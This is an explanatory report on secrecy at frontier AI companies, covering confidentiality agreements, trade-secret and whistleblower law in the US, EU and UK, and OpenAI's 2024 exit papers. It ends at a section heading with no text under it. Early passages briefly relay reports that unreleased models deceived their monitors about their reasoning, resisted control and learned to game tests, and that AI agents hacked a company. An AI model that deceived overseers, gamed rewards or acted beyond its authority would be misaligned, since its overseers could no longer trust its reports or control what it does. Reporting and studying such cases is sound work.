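# Secrecy at AI companies: trade secrets, non-disclosure agreements and the flow of safety information

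## What AI companies keep secret and who could report a danger

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence keep most of what they know about their own systems confidential. Much of this is ordinary commercial knowledge, such as how to train a model cheaply. Some of it is safety information, meaning facts about the risks of an AI system or the state of its safeguards, such as test results, incidents and breaches of a company's own safety policy. The first to learn it are insiders, who include current and former employees, contractors, and outside evaluators with access to a company's non-public information. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, though statutes set their own numerical thresholds for who counts. The stakes are highest at these companies because their staff test a new model, and often use it internally, before anyone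 outside sees it.

Suppose six engineers at an AI company test a model a month before its release and find that it can break into a well-defended corporate network with no human help. Their manager and a few executives also know, but customers and regulators do not. Whether anyone else finds out depends on what the people who know are allowed to say, to whom, and what they would risk by saying it.

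The example is invented, but it closely resembles what has been reported. In late 2026 the news outlet Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading frontier developers. Daily Sabah relayed in *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* that some of the most advanced unreleased models reportedly gave deceptive explanations of their reasoning to satisfy human monitors. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* reports that sources also described tests in which people found the systems hard, and sometimes impossible, to control. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold a model back even if doing so hurt the company. Axios did not name the employees, and readers cannot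 check their account against the test records.

### What a frontier developer keeps secret

AI companies' most closely guarded secret is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The table lists the main secrets and why two audiences would want them.

| Secret | What a competitor would gain | What the public would need in order to judge risk |
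|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The finished product without the cost of training | How well the company guards them against theft |
| Training methods | A recipe to copy | Whether a method teaches the model to cheat or to hide its reasoning |
| Training data | Sources, suppliers and selection | Whether the data contain illegal or sabotaged material |
| Test results | How good the unreleased model is, and at what | Which dangerous capabilities testers found, and how hard they looked |
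| Incidents | Some lessons, and a rival's embarrassment | What happened, whom it harmed, whether it could recur |
| Launch decisions | Dates and product plans | Whether the company followed its own safety policy |

Outsiders don't need a model's weights to judge how dangerous it is. Training methods are harder to separate from safety information. Axios's sources partly blame reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for passing tests and can learn to game them. A full account of that problem would describe the training set-up, which a rival would like to read. Similarly, the public can learn about a danger from the six engineers' result, but competitors can also learn how far ahead the company is, and criminals can learn what to try.

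In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) think this conflict is smaller than companies suppose. They argue that facts competitors already know can be made public with little harm, and that sensitive commercial facts can go to a government that keeps them secure. They would publish general descriptions of a risk but give details of a specific vulnerability first to the people who can fix it. They also believe that the industry could currently disclose more without giving up anything of value, but this is a judgement and they do not measure it. They cite a 2024 index of 14 large developers, which shows only how little companies disclosed at the time, with average scores of 47% for transparency about risks and 31% for transparency about the measures against them.

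### What holds insiders back

The most visible restraint on employees is their contract. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a promise not to reveal specified confidential information. A non-disparagement clause goes further and bars criticism of the company, even if it uses true or public facts. In June 2024, 13 current and former workers with ties to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote in an open letter that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", as Engadget reported in *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*. Weeks earlier, the news site Vox had revealed that OpenAI made departing staff choose between signing a non-disparagement agreement and risking the loss of shares they had already earned. People bound by these agreements can still speak out, but they bear the legal risk themselves while everyone else benefits from the warning.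 Christopher Wylie, who exposed the political data firm Cambridge Analytica, risked liability under his NDA, and federal inquiries followed his disclosure.

Trade-secret law applies even where no contract does. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner can sue a person who reveals it, with exceptions for some confidential reports to officials. A company that wants this protection has reason to restrict access to information broadly, including safety findings kept in the same files as commercial ones. Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, treats the secrecy of proprietary algorithms as a central obstacle to holding their makers to account, and proposes whistleblower protection as part of the remedy. She wrote about discrimination by algorithms,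 but her argument applies reasonably well to dangerous capabilities, except that the details of a dangerous capability can help an attacker, which is seldom true of a biased hiring tool.

Even without legal restrictions, competition can discourage companies from disclosing dangers. A company that announces an alarming test result while its rivals say nothing may lose customers and time to them. Bommasani and colleagues accept that competitive pressure can discourage openness, but argue that companies would compete to look careful if every developer had to disclose and someone independent checked. Anthropic's position fits that logic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the company's stock-market filing as a commitment to bring in outside evaluators on its own, but to slow the pace of development only if the rest of the industry does too. Executives also worry that staff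 will give away trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* grants that this worry is fair.

### At-will employment and pay in shares

Most American employees work at will, which means their employer can dismiss them at any time, without notice, for any reason the law does not forbid. Harming someone because they made a report is called retaliation, and dismissal is its most obvious form. Other forms include demotion, lawsuits and loss of equity. Transformer noted in December 2025 that most OpenAI staff are at-will employees and that dismissal could cost them lucrative future payouts.

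Those payouts come from grants of shares, or of options to buy shares at a fixed price, which employees earn in instalments over several years. This process is called vesting. On ordinary terms, employees who leave keep the equity that has vested and lose the rest. If a $4 million grant of shares vests evenly over four years, an engineer dismissed after one year keeps $1 million and forfeits $3 million. If the share price has tripled by then, the shares she forfeits are worth $9 million, so the faster a company grows, the more an employee loses by being dismissed.

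Young technology companies have long paid staff partly in shares, which require no cash up front and give people a reason to stay. AI companies do this on a much larger scale. OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million for each of roughly 4,000 employees, around 34 times the average at 18 large technology companies in the year before they went public, according to Wall Street Journal figures in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. Much of this is due to competition for researchers. Meta had offered some senior people packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and hired more than 20 OpenAI employees, and OpenAI responded with bonuses and larger grants. It also ended its six-month "cliff", the initial period in which nothing vests, so new hires who leave early can now keep some shares. In *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs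 every major tech IPO*, Jacobs describes the cliff as a standard tool for managing turnover.

The pattern holds outside California. Ingham (2026) reported in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* that OpenAI's British subsidiary spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff that year, or about £2.3 million each. According to BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*, a short digest of a Guardian story, about £168 million of that was shares and £87 million was salaries.

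Anthropic's filing shows how much money still depends on employees staying at the company. On 30 June 2026 its option holders had paper gains of $98.2 billion, of which $50.1 billion had vested, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. By 30 September the gains had reached $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026). That left roughly $46 billion unvested, slightly less than in June, not counting other stock awards. Nobody outside the company knows how these gains are divided among individuals.

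Equity probably gives employees a reason to keep quiet, but also the money to speak up. Unvested shares discourage disclosure, and vested shares do so less strongly, since a disclosure could lower the share price. After the listing, most Anthropic staff could sell only 10% of their holdings on the first trading day and another 35% after the annual results. But an employee who has already sold a few million dollars' worth can afford to resign or hire a lawyer, as few nurses or aircraft mechanics can.

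### The routes out of the company

The six engineers can pass on their result through internal channels (a manager, a compliance office, an anonymous hotline or the board) or external ones (regulators, legislators or the press). An engineer who uses either kind of channel to report wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it is a whistleblower.

**Manager.** Nearly everyone who raises a concern starts with their manager. A journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers wrote in Transformer that they usually raised a concern informally more than once, then tried the official channel, and went to the press last. He met only people whom the earlier steps had failed, because an engineer whose manager had delayed the launch, for example, had no reason to call a reporter.

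A hotline lets an employee bypass a manager who will not listen, but someone still has to answer the complaint. As of December 2025, OpenAI's reporting channels went through its legal team, which would also defend the company if a complaint became a dispute.

**Board.** Directors who are independent of a company's executives can overrule them. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors who are to form a majority of the board. The seven founders together hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. On thezvi's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. An engineer's complaint to the board about a founder's launch decision may therefore also end up with the founders.

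A regulator can demand records that an engineer could not safely take from the company. The European Union's AI Act lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, and the EU opened a secure reporting tool in November 2025. Whistleblowers are safer if their report counts as a protected disclosure, for which the law forbids retaliation or bars liability. Bommasani and colleagues point out that many existing laws cover only reports of lawbreaking. A company that releases a model against its own safety policy, however, may break no law. In some other fields, state reward programmes also pay whistleblowers a share of the penalties that their information leads to.

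**Legislature.** After the Axios story, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". A congressional committee can summon witnesses and make the matter public, but a single member who writes to a company can only make requests.

**Outside evaluator.** In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked the software company Hugging Face. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, examine internal records of the attack. Unlike most regulators and reporters, evaluators can understand a test log. But the company decides what they see. Bommasani and colleagues want the public to know whether the company also pays the evaluators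 and limits what they may disclose.

**Publication.** The company can publish the result. When it does, readers get the most detail, but the company chooses the wording. Anthropic's prospectus lists 88 risk factors over 93 pages, and in the first, Anthropic tells investors that its models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". Investors learn from this that such behaviour occurs, but not what a recent test found.

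A journalist can reach the whole public at once and needs nobody's permission to publish. But readers must often trust unnamed people, as with Axios, and the source usually has less legal protection than someone who went to an official.

### Reports, leaks and resignation statements

A report goes to someone who can act on it. A leak passes confidential material to an outsider without permission, whatever the motive. A resignation statement is a public message on leaving, and it can express a judgement without revealing confidential facts such as test results, as in "I no longer trust this company to launch safely." A statement like that is the easiest of the three to defend under an NDA, though a non-disparagement clause would still cover it. It is also the least useful to a regulator, who learns that someone is worried but little about what to inspect.

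People dispute whether a disclosure is a leak or whistleblowing. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. An OpenAI spokesperson said that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Casar called them whistleblowers. Balesni wrote that he had never shared the company's intellectual property and that the stated reason was a pretext. The same conversation with an evaluator could be both a leak under the company's policy and a warning in the public interest, and an outsider who has not seen what was shared cannot determine which description fits better.

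### The problem of observing silence

The known cases of AI companies concealing a danger are a poor sample of the whole, because a case becomes known only when secrecy fails, at least in part. The number of reports is also a misleading measure. A hotline may receive no complaints in a year because the company is safe or because its employees are afraid to report, and complaints may rise because there is more danger or because employees trust the hotline more. The dismissed OpenAI researchers said that their firing was having a chilling effect on former colleagues. If they are right, those colleagues are avoiding conversations they would otherwise have had, and a count of reports would not show this.

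Karl Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, which campaigns for better reporting systems, wants companies to publish how often staff use internal channels and what came of each complaint. These statistics would help somewhat, but they would leave out people who never complained. Koch's own experience shows how easily information can stay out of the public record. One AI company sent his group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign, and he declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

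A company's internal records sometimes become public decades later. Bommasani and colleagues recount how ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, published a booklet that played down climate risk, six months after its own task force had heard that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Outsiders can compare what was known privately with what was said publicly because someone wrote the findings down and the papers survived. There is no such record when an engineer decides not to run a test or not to put her doubts in an email.

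The available evidence therefore covers different aspects of secrecy. Legal texts and leaked contracts show what insiders are allowed to say, the cases of those who spoke show the consequences they faced, and audits of company publications show what companies don't make public. Surveys show which fears employees are willing to admit. Statistical and laboratory studies from other industries can test whether a given rule changes behaviour, but the workplaces they study may not resemble an AI company.

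## What trade-secret and employment law allow an employee to disclose

If an employee reveals a danger at her company, the company can sue her for disclosing its secrets, and it can fire her. Separate laws cover lawsuits and dismissals. In the United States, most of these laws protect her only if she reports that someone has broken the law, and a company can release a dangerous AI model without breaking any law. These laws apply to every industry, and statutes written for AI, such as California's SB 53, add to them.

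### What counts as a trade secret

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets American companies sue in federal court over the theft of a trade secret. Almost any business, scientific or technical information can qualify, written down or not. Its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The World Intellectual Property Organization reproduces the full federal chapter on trade secrets.

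A model's weights clearly meet both conditions, but a test result showing that the model is dangerous is harder to classify. The definition requires that someone else could profit from the information, whereas a company benefits from hiding bad news mainly because the news would put customers off. A rival might well profit from a full test log, but the company would have a much weaker claim over a single sentence saying that the model failed a safety test.

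An employee misappropriates a trade secret if she discloses it without consent after learning it under a duty to keep it secret. This is true even if she learned it in the ordinary course of her work or was not paid to disclose it. Nearly everyone who has signed an NDA owes such a duty. The definition also covers people who pass on a secret knowing that it came from someone under such a duty. As written, that includes reporters and outside evaluators, although the constitutional protection of the press would make it hard to sue a newspaper.

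The company can ask a court for an injunction and compensation. If the employee acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can award additional damages of up to twice the compensation, plus legal fees. So if the disclosure cost the company $5 million, she could owe $15 million before fees. In extraordinary circumstances, a court can order officers to seize her laptop before she can respond, with a hearing within seven days.

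Prosecutors have to prove more than a company does in a civil suit. Theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years in prison, but only if the person meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically and knew that the owner would be harmed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024). Economic espionage carries up to 15 years and requires that the person intended or knew that a foreign government or its agents would benefit. An engineer who sends a test result to a regulator because it worries her would rarely fit either description, so she is more likely to be sued than prosecuted.

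### The immunity for confidential reports

The Act also contains an immunity clause, section 1833(b) of the federal criminal code. It protects a person from liability under any federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret, if the recipient, manner and purpose of the disclosure all meet the clause's conditions. It covers any individual, including contractors. The Government Publishing Office's *Exceptions to prohibitions*, an official copy of the code signed in September 2025, has the same wording.

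The recipient must be an attorney or a federal, state or local government official. The official doesn't need to have power over the matter, and the disclosure can be indirect, for example through the employee's lawyer. Foreign officials don't qualify, so this clause gives no immunity to an engineer in California who sends a test log to the European Commission.

The employee must make the disclosure in confidence, so a public post addressed to the attorney general would not count. She can also include the secret in a court filing if she files it under seal, which keeps the document from the public.

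The hardest requirement to meet is that she must disclose the secret "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". Because the violation only has to be "suspected", she doesn't have to prove that anyone broke the law, or even turn out to be right. But if she also hoped to delay the launch, the company's lawyers could argue that reporting wasn't her sole purpose.

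Suppose researchers find that a model can guide a novice through most of the steps for growing a dangerous pathogen. The company adds safeguards that the researchers think are weak, releases the model, and makes no false statement about it. The company may have broken no general law. A researcher who then privately sends the test result to a health official is reporting a danger rather than a suspected violation of law, so the immunity clause as written doesn't cover her. It would cover her if she disclosed a trade secret to report that the company was illegally dumping solvent, even though that is far less dangerous.

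Before 2016, the exception covered only reports to a government body with lawful authority over the suspected violation. That year, an amendment by Senators Leahy and Grassley, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, replaced it with the current clause, which permits disclosure to any government official, to an attorney or in a sealed court filing. The amendment made it much easier to find a permitted recipient, but it kept the requirement that the report concern a violation of law.

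An employee whose report meets every condition still faces other risks. The clause gives immunity under trade-secret law but doesn't mention breach of contract, so the company could still sue under the NDA, and a court would have to decide whether to enforce it. The clause also doesn't forbid the company to dismiss her. If it dismisses her and she sues for retaliation, she may give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case under seal. The clause doesn't excuse unlawful access, such as breaking into a colleague's files to find evidence.

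Employers must include notice of the immunity in any agreement that governs confidential information, or refer there to a policy document on reporting suspected violations. An employer that does neither loses only the right to the extra damages and legal fees. The engineer who might have owed $15 million would still owe $5 million, which is enough to ruin most people.

### How the European Union and Britain differ

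The EU (2016) wrote a broader exception into its Trade Secrets Directive, which member states had to turn into national law. Under Article 5, a court must dismiss a trade-secret claim if the person disclosed the secret to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and acted to protect the general public interest. Britain uses employment law instead. Under the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, any clause in an agreement between a worker and an employer is void so far as it purports to stop the worker from making a protected disclosure.

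| | US immunity clause | EU Directive, Article 5 | UK Employment Rights Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she must be revealing | A suspected violation of law | Misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity | Any of several listed matters, including danger to health or safety |
| Who may receive it | US officials, attorneys and courts | No limit on recipients | Employer, legal adviser or approved regulator; others under stricter conditions |
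| What it protects her from | Liability under trade-secret law | Trade-secret claims | Gagging clauses and retaliation |

The Directive's exception presumably covers more than illegal activity, since the drafters would not otherwise have needed the words "misconduct" and "wrongdoing". Concealing a dangerous test result from customers plausibly qualifies. It is less clear that a company commits wrongdoing by openly accepting a risk that one of its engineers considers too high. The Directive's preamble limits the exception to disclosures that reveal "directly relevant" misconduct, but lets courts excuse someone who had every reason to believe in good faith that she met the conditions.

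The European Commission's first proposal for the directive paid little attention to whistleblowers, and the European Parliament pushed for stronger exceptions (Abazi 2016). German business federations objected in BDI's *Trade secrets* (2016) that the resulting text protected informants too strongly. Their concern was reasonable, because the exception in Article 5 does not require an employee to go to a regulator before giving a company's secrets to the press. But the exception only defeats trade-secret claims. Protection against dismissal comes from a separate 2019 EU directive, which covers breaches of EU law in listed fields.

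The British law comes closest to covering unregulated danger. A disclosure qualifies if the worker reasonably believes it is in the public interest and tends to show that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". She doesn't have to identify a broken law. On this basis, the researchers with the pathogen result could report it to their employer or to a regulator the government has approved for the subject. Many agency workers and contractors have the same protection.

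Parliament set stricter conditions for going to a newspaper. The worker must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably in all the circumstances. She normally also needs a reason for going outside the official channels, such as having already told her employer or reasonably fearing retaliation if she did. If the failure is exceptionally serious, she can go to the press without such a reason. She cannot be certain in advance that a tribunal will find a model's behaviour serious enough or her choice of newspaper reasonable.

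Recent British reforms have mostly concerned harassment. Sexual harassment became a qualifying subject for whistleblower protection on 6 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Strengthening protections for whistleblowers*. A further rule, due in 2027, will void agreements that stop workers from speaking about harassment or discrimination, according to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025*. Neither reform changes the law on safety disclosures. Ireland's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (Law Reform Commission text, 2014) contains a similar ban on gagging clauses.

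### Other American limits on secrecy agreements

#### Reports to the securities regulator

Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation. A company may not enforce, or threaten to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against such a report, with an exception for legal advice. The rule was in force in June 2026, according to eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. It also applies to private companies, and the SEC has enforced it against several, according to ACC, an association of in-house lawyers. OpenAI insiders relied on the rule in a 2024 complaint about the company's agreements.

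The SEC still enforces the rule. In May 2026 it settled a case against the shoe retailer Foot Locker, whose separation agreements let staff talk to the agency but made them give up any whistleblower award. About 148 departing employees signed, according to the SEC's order, *In re Foot Locker* (2026). The agency found a violation without having to show that Foot Locker had enforced the clause or deterred anyone. The penalty was $148,000, or about $1,000 per agreement, a negligible sum for a large AI company.

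Every case the SEC has brought under the rule has ended in a settlement, so no court has ruled on whether such clauses actually stop people from reporting, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) points out. However, a federal court in New York rejected an argument that the SEC had exceeded its authority in making the rule, according to the National Law Review.

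The difficulty for an AI employee is connecting a danger to securities law. A company that falsely tells investors its models passed every important safety test may be committing fraud, whether or not its shares trade publicly. If it tells investors nothing false or misleading, the danger alone gives the SEC little to investigate.

#### Labour law

The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees, unionised or not, the right to discuss their working conditions and act together to improve them. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ruled in *McLaren Macomb* (2023) that under this right an employer breaks the law by offering non-supervisory staff a severance agreement with overly broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms, even if nobody signs (Thompson Coburn, 2026). The following year, a judge applied the ruling to Meta and found that the company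 had unlawfully made more than 7,000 former employees sign such agreements to receive severance pay (DiFeliciantonio, 2024).

This protection is narrower than it sounds for an employee worried about an AI model. The Board's top lawyer wrote in 2023 that workers could talk to the media about safety issues, according to Axios' *Labor Board says non-disparagement clauses are unlawful* (2023), but she was referring to their working conditions. A lab technician who fears exposure to a toxin has a clear case, but a programmer who fears that criminals will use her employer's model against a hospital would have to connect that concern about the product to her own work.

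The right does not cover supervisors, with a narrow exception that Mintz's *Who Actually Is the Boss?* discusses. A supervisor is broadly someone who uses independent judgement to hire, dismiss, discipline or direct other staff, so a researcher who leads a small team may count as one. The people who take part in launch decisions have the most information to disclose, and they are probably more likely than junior engineers to be supervisors.

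*McLaren Macomb* may also be overruled soon. In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel withdrew the guidance on enforcing it, though the ruling stood, according to Perkins Coie (2026). The Board applied the ruling in April 2026 in a case involving Prime Communications. Two members said then that they were open to reconsidering it but lacked the three-member majority needed to overrule it, as Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026) reports.

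Republicans gained a 3–1 majority on the National Labor Relations Board in August. By tradition the Board needs three votes to overturn a precedent, according to HR Law Watch's *NLRB Composition Shifts With Macy’s Arrival* (2026). Foley & Lardner's *Republicans Gain 3-1 Majority on National Labor Relations Board* (2026) lists *McLaren Macomb* among the rulings widely expected to be challenged. The current general counsel, Crystal Carey, put the precedent on severance gag clauses first among those she wants to challenge when a suitable case arises, according to Foley & Lardner's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb*. If an employee leaving an AI company signs an exit agreement today, the ruling may no longer protect her in a year.

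#### State law

California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, matters most because so many frontier developers have their main offices in the state. It forbids retaliation against an employee who reports a violation of any federal, state or local law to a government agency or within the company, and it forbids policies that prevent such reports. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, pointed out that the state's advisers had left this statute out of a draft on AI whistleblowing. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a law, so she is still protected if she makes an honest and reasonable mistake. But the section exempts employers' actions against staff who breach the confidentiality of trade-secret information, and a company would probably invoke this exemption against anyone who handed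 over a full test log.

Another California law bars employers from using separation agreements to stop people from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace. Like section 1102.5, it covers only what the employee has reason to think is illegal.

Other legislatures have passed broader laws, under which a worker who reports a danger does not have to name a broken law. Illinois protects employees who believe in good faith that an activity poses "a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". Federal civil servants have a similar protection, and railway workers may report a hazardous safety or security condition. In each case the worker still has to show how serious the danger is, or at least that she reported it in good faith.

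### Trade-secret cases at AI companies

The best-known criminal case involves Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. Prosecutors said he copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account while secretly working with technology companies in China. A San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

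AI companies have also gone to court over staff who move to a rival. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, accusing him of taking files about its chatbot Grok after he had accepted a job at OpenAI. The next month xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to obtain trade secrets. OpenAI denied this.

All three cases concerned commercially valuable technology that someone had allegedly taken for another company's use, which is the harm trade-secret law exists to prevent. They show that companies have good reason to guard their technical files. None involved a safety disclosure, so they give little indication of how a judge would treat a researcher who gave a single test result to an official. They also don't show that companies leave such researchers alone, because a lawyer's letter can silence someone without a suit reaching court.

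### A dangerous result missing from a published report

A hypothetical researcher works at a private AI company in San Francisco, leads no team, and has signed an ordinary NDA. Her company publishes a report on a new model's cyber abilities that describes nine tests and concludes that the model poses little risk. She ran a tenth test, in which the model broke into a copy of a hospital's network without help, but the report does not mention it. Under laws not written specifically for AI, her legal position if she discloses the test depends heavily on whom she tells.

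She can describe the whole test to her manager, since sharing a company's secret with someone authorised to know it is not misappropriation and does not breach the NDA. The main risk is dismissal. Section 1102.5 probably protects her if she says that the report misleads customers and may break consumer-protection law, and has reasonable cause to think so, but probably not if she says only that the model frightens her. Because her protection may depend on how she describes the same danger, she would do well to see a lawyer before she raises it. The federal immunity lets her show a secret to an attorney in confidence in order to report a suspected violation.

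**The state attorney general** is her strongest external channel, because that office enforces consumer-protection law and the omission may be deceptive. If she sends the result in confidence and solely to report that suspected violation, she has immunity from trade-secret claims. Section 1102.5 protects her from retaliation but has an exception for trade secrets, so she should send the pages that show the omission and leave out the model's design. If the company used the same report to raise money, she could also write to the SEC, and Rule 21F-17 would bar the company from using the NDA to stop her.

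Her protection weakens if the company can show that it never promised a complete list of tests. Omitting a result is harder to prosecute than lying about one. She could still argue that she suspected a violation, but a judge would have to find her suspicion genuine.

**An outside evaluator.** An evaluator may understand the test log better than any official, but is neither an official nor, usually, an attorney. If the company has hired the evaluator and agreed to share such results, the employee has its consent. Otherwise she risks claims for misappropriation and breach of the NDA, and section 1102.5 does not cover a report to a private research group. If the evaluator passed the result on to an official, she might argue that she was reaching that official "indirectly". That argument would be risky, particularly if the evaluator also discussed the result with other people.

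If the employee goes to a newspaper, the federal immunity does not apply, because a reporter is not an official and publication is not confidential. Section 1102.5 does not apply either. Labour law could protect a complaint about working conditions that she made with colleagues, but a story about the missing test is mainly about the product. If she told the reporter only that she had lost confidence in the company's honesty, she might not reveal a trade secret, but she could still lose her job.

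Her prospects would be better in Europe. In London, she could raise the missing test with her employer and go to the press if nothing happened. A tribunal might well protect her if it found her choice reasonable. In Paris, a trade-secret claim against her would probably fail if the court accepted that the company had committed misconduct and that she had acted in the public interest.

### Whether existing law protects serious reports

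People who think existing law is good enough can point to how much of it the San Francisco researcher was able to use. Companies that conceal a grave danger usually have to mislead somebody, and misleading customers, investors or the government is often illegal. The employee only has to suspect a violation or have reasonable cause to believe there is one, and she can consult an attorney without losing her immunity. On this view, the law already protects most reports that matter, as long as she takes them to an official, and extending that protection would mainly help people who want to publish their employer's secrets.

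Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine a company that finds its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks, adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, and misrepresents the test results in public. They consider it highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law. A prosecutor might find a fitting charge after a disaster, but an employee has to decide whether to report before one happens. They doubt that she would have any legal recourse if the company fired her for a confidential report to the right agency. They wrote in mid-2025, before SB 53 became law, but the general statutes have not changed on this point.

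In that hypothetical the company lies, which gives a lawyer some basis for a legal argument. The gap in protection is wider if the company stays silent, or admits the risk and releases the model anyway. The pathogen researchers are in this position. Under the general law they have almost nothing to rely on in California, though they would have a good case in Britain and a reasonable one in Illinois. The 13 AI workers who signed the 2024 open letter complained about this gap, saying that ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity" while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

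Bullock and Arnold advise against making whistleblower protection depend on whether a company has broken its own safety policy, because a company could then reduce its exposure by promising less. They prefer the test that already applies to federal civil servants, a reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger. They accept that too broad a law could let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors, and they are content to limit protection to reports made inside the company or to government officials. A bill in Congress takes this approach.

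Most engineers are not lawyers and will struggle to tell whether a danger they have found also involves a legal violation, and the company's NDA is unlikely to help them. Bullock and Arnold think courts might well refuse to enforce a broad NDA against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a suit could still keep her quiet.

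## What employment and exit agreements at AI companies have said

The best-documented threats against insiders at an AI company are in the documents that OpenAI gave departing staff until May 2024. These documents put at risk shares that people had already earned, so the threats had force without a lawsuit.

### The papers OpenAI gave departing staff

In May 2024 the two leaders of OpenAI's team on long-term AI risk resigned within days of each other, and hardly any former employee would discuss why. On 17 May, Piper (2024) offered an explanation in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. She had seen an exit agreement that forbade former staff to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it, according to a passage that the blogger Willison (2024) reproduced. On 22 May Vox, the site Piper wrote for, published key documents.

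A departing OpenAI employee received a "general release", in which she gave up legal claims against the company, and a letter telling her to sign within 60 days if she wanted to keep her vested units, the company's form of equity. But in two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. A company representative refused one employee an extra week, and another representative warned an employee who had asked for two extra weeks that not signing "could impact your equity".

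*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces several broad clauses from OpenAI's agreements. The employee promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party in a way calculated to harm its reputation. She also had to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever". If she broke these promises, she was liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit, so the damages could in theory exceed everything she owned.

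Another clause forbade her to "interfere" with OpenAI's relationships with investors, suppliers and employees. According to the post, this banned almost anything that could hurt the business. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had been subject to one of these agreements, thought it only stopped people from taking those relationships for themselves. An employee with a week to decide could not have known which reading a court would prefer.

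The documents that Vox obtained carried the names of senior executives.

| Document | Main terms | Who signed for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to departing staff | Sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people |
| Exit agreement | Lifelong secrecy and non-disparagement | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |
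| Incorporation papers of the company that handles OpenAI's equity, 10 April 2023 | Staff who don't sign a release lose their vested units; OpenAI may cut a dismissed employee's units to zero and decide who can take part in share sales | Sam Altman, chief executive |

In a contract, each side normally gives the other something, which lawyers call consideration. A company that wants a departing employee to stay silent usually offers severance pay, which the employee can refuse without losing anything they already have. OpenAI instead offered departing employees equity they had already earned, which they stood to lose if they refused. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

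One man refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI's later letter to him no longer threatened to cancel his units, but told him he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Staff at a private company can't sell their shares on a stock exchange, so they often have to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges. Someone shut out of these sales could own shares worth millions on paper and have no practical way to sell them. OpenAI could exclude him from the sales and still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's equity. Vox could not establish who had authorised the letter.

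### What OpenAI's executives said they had known

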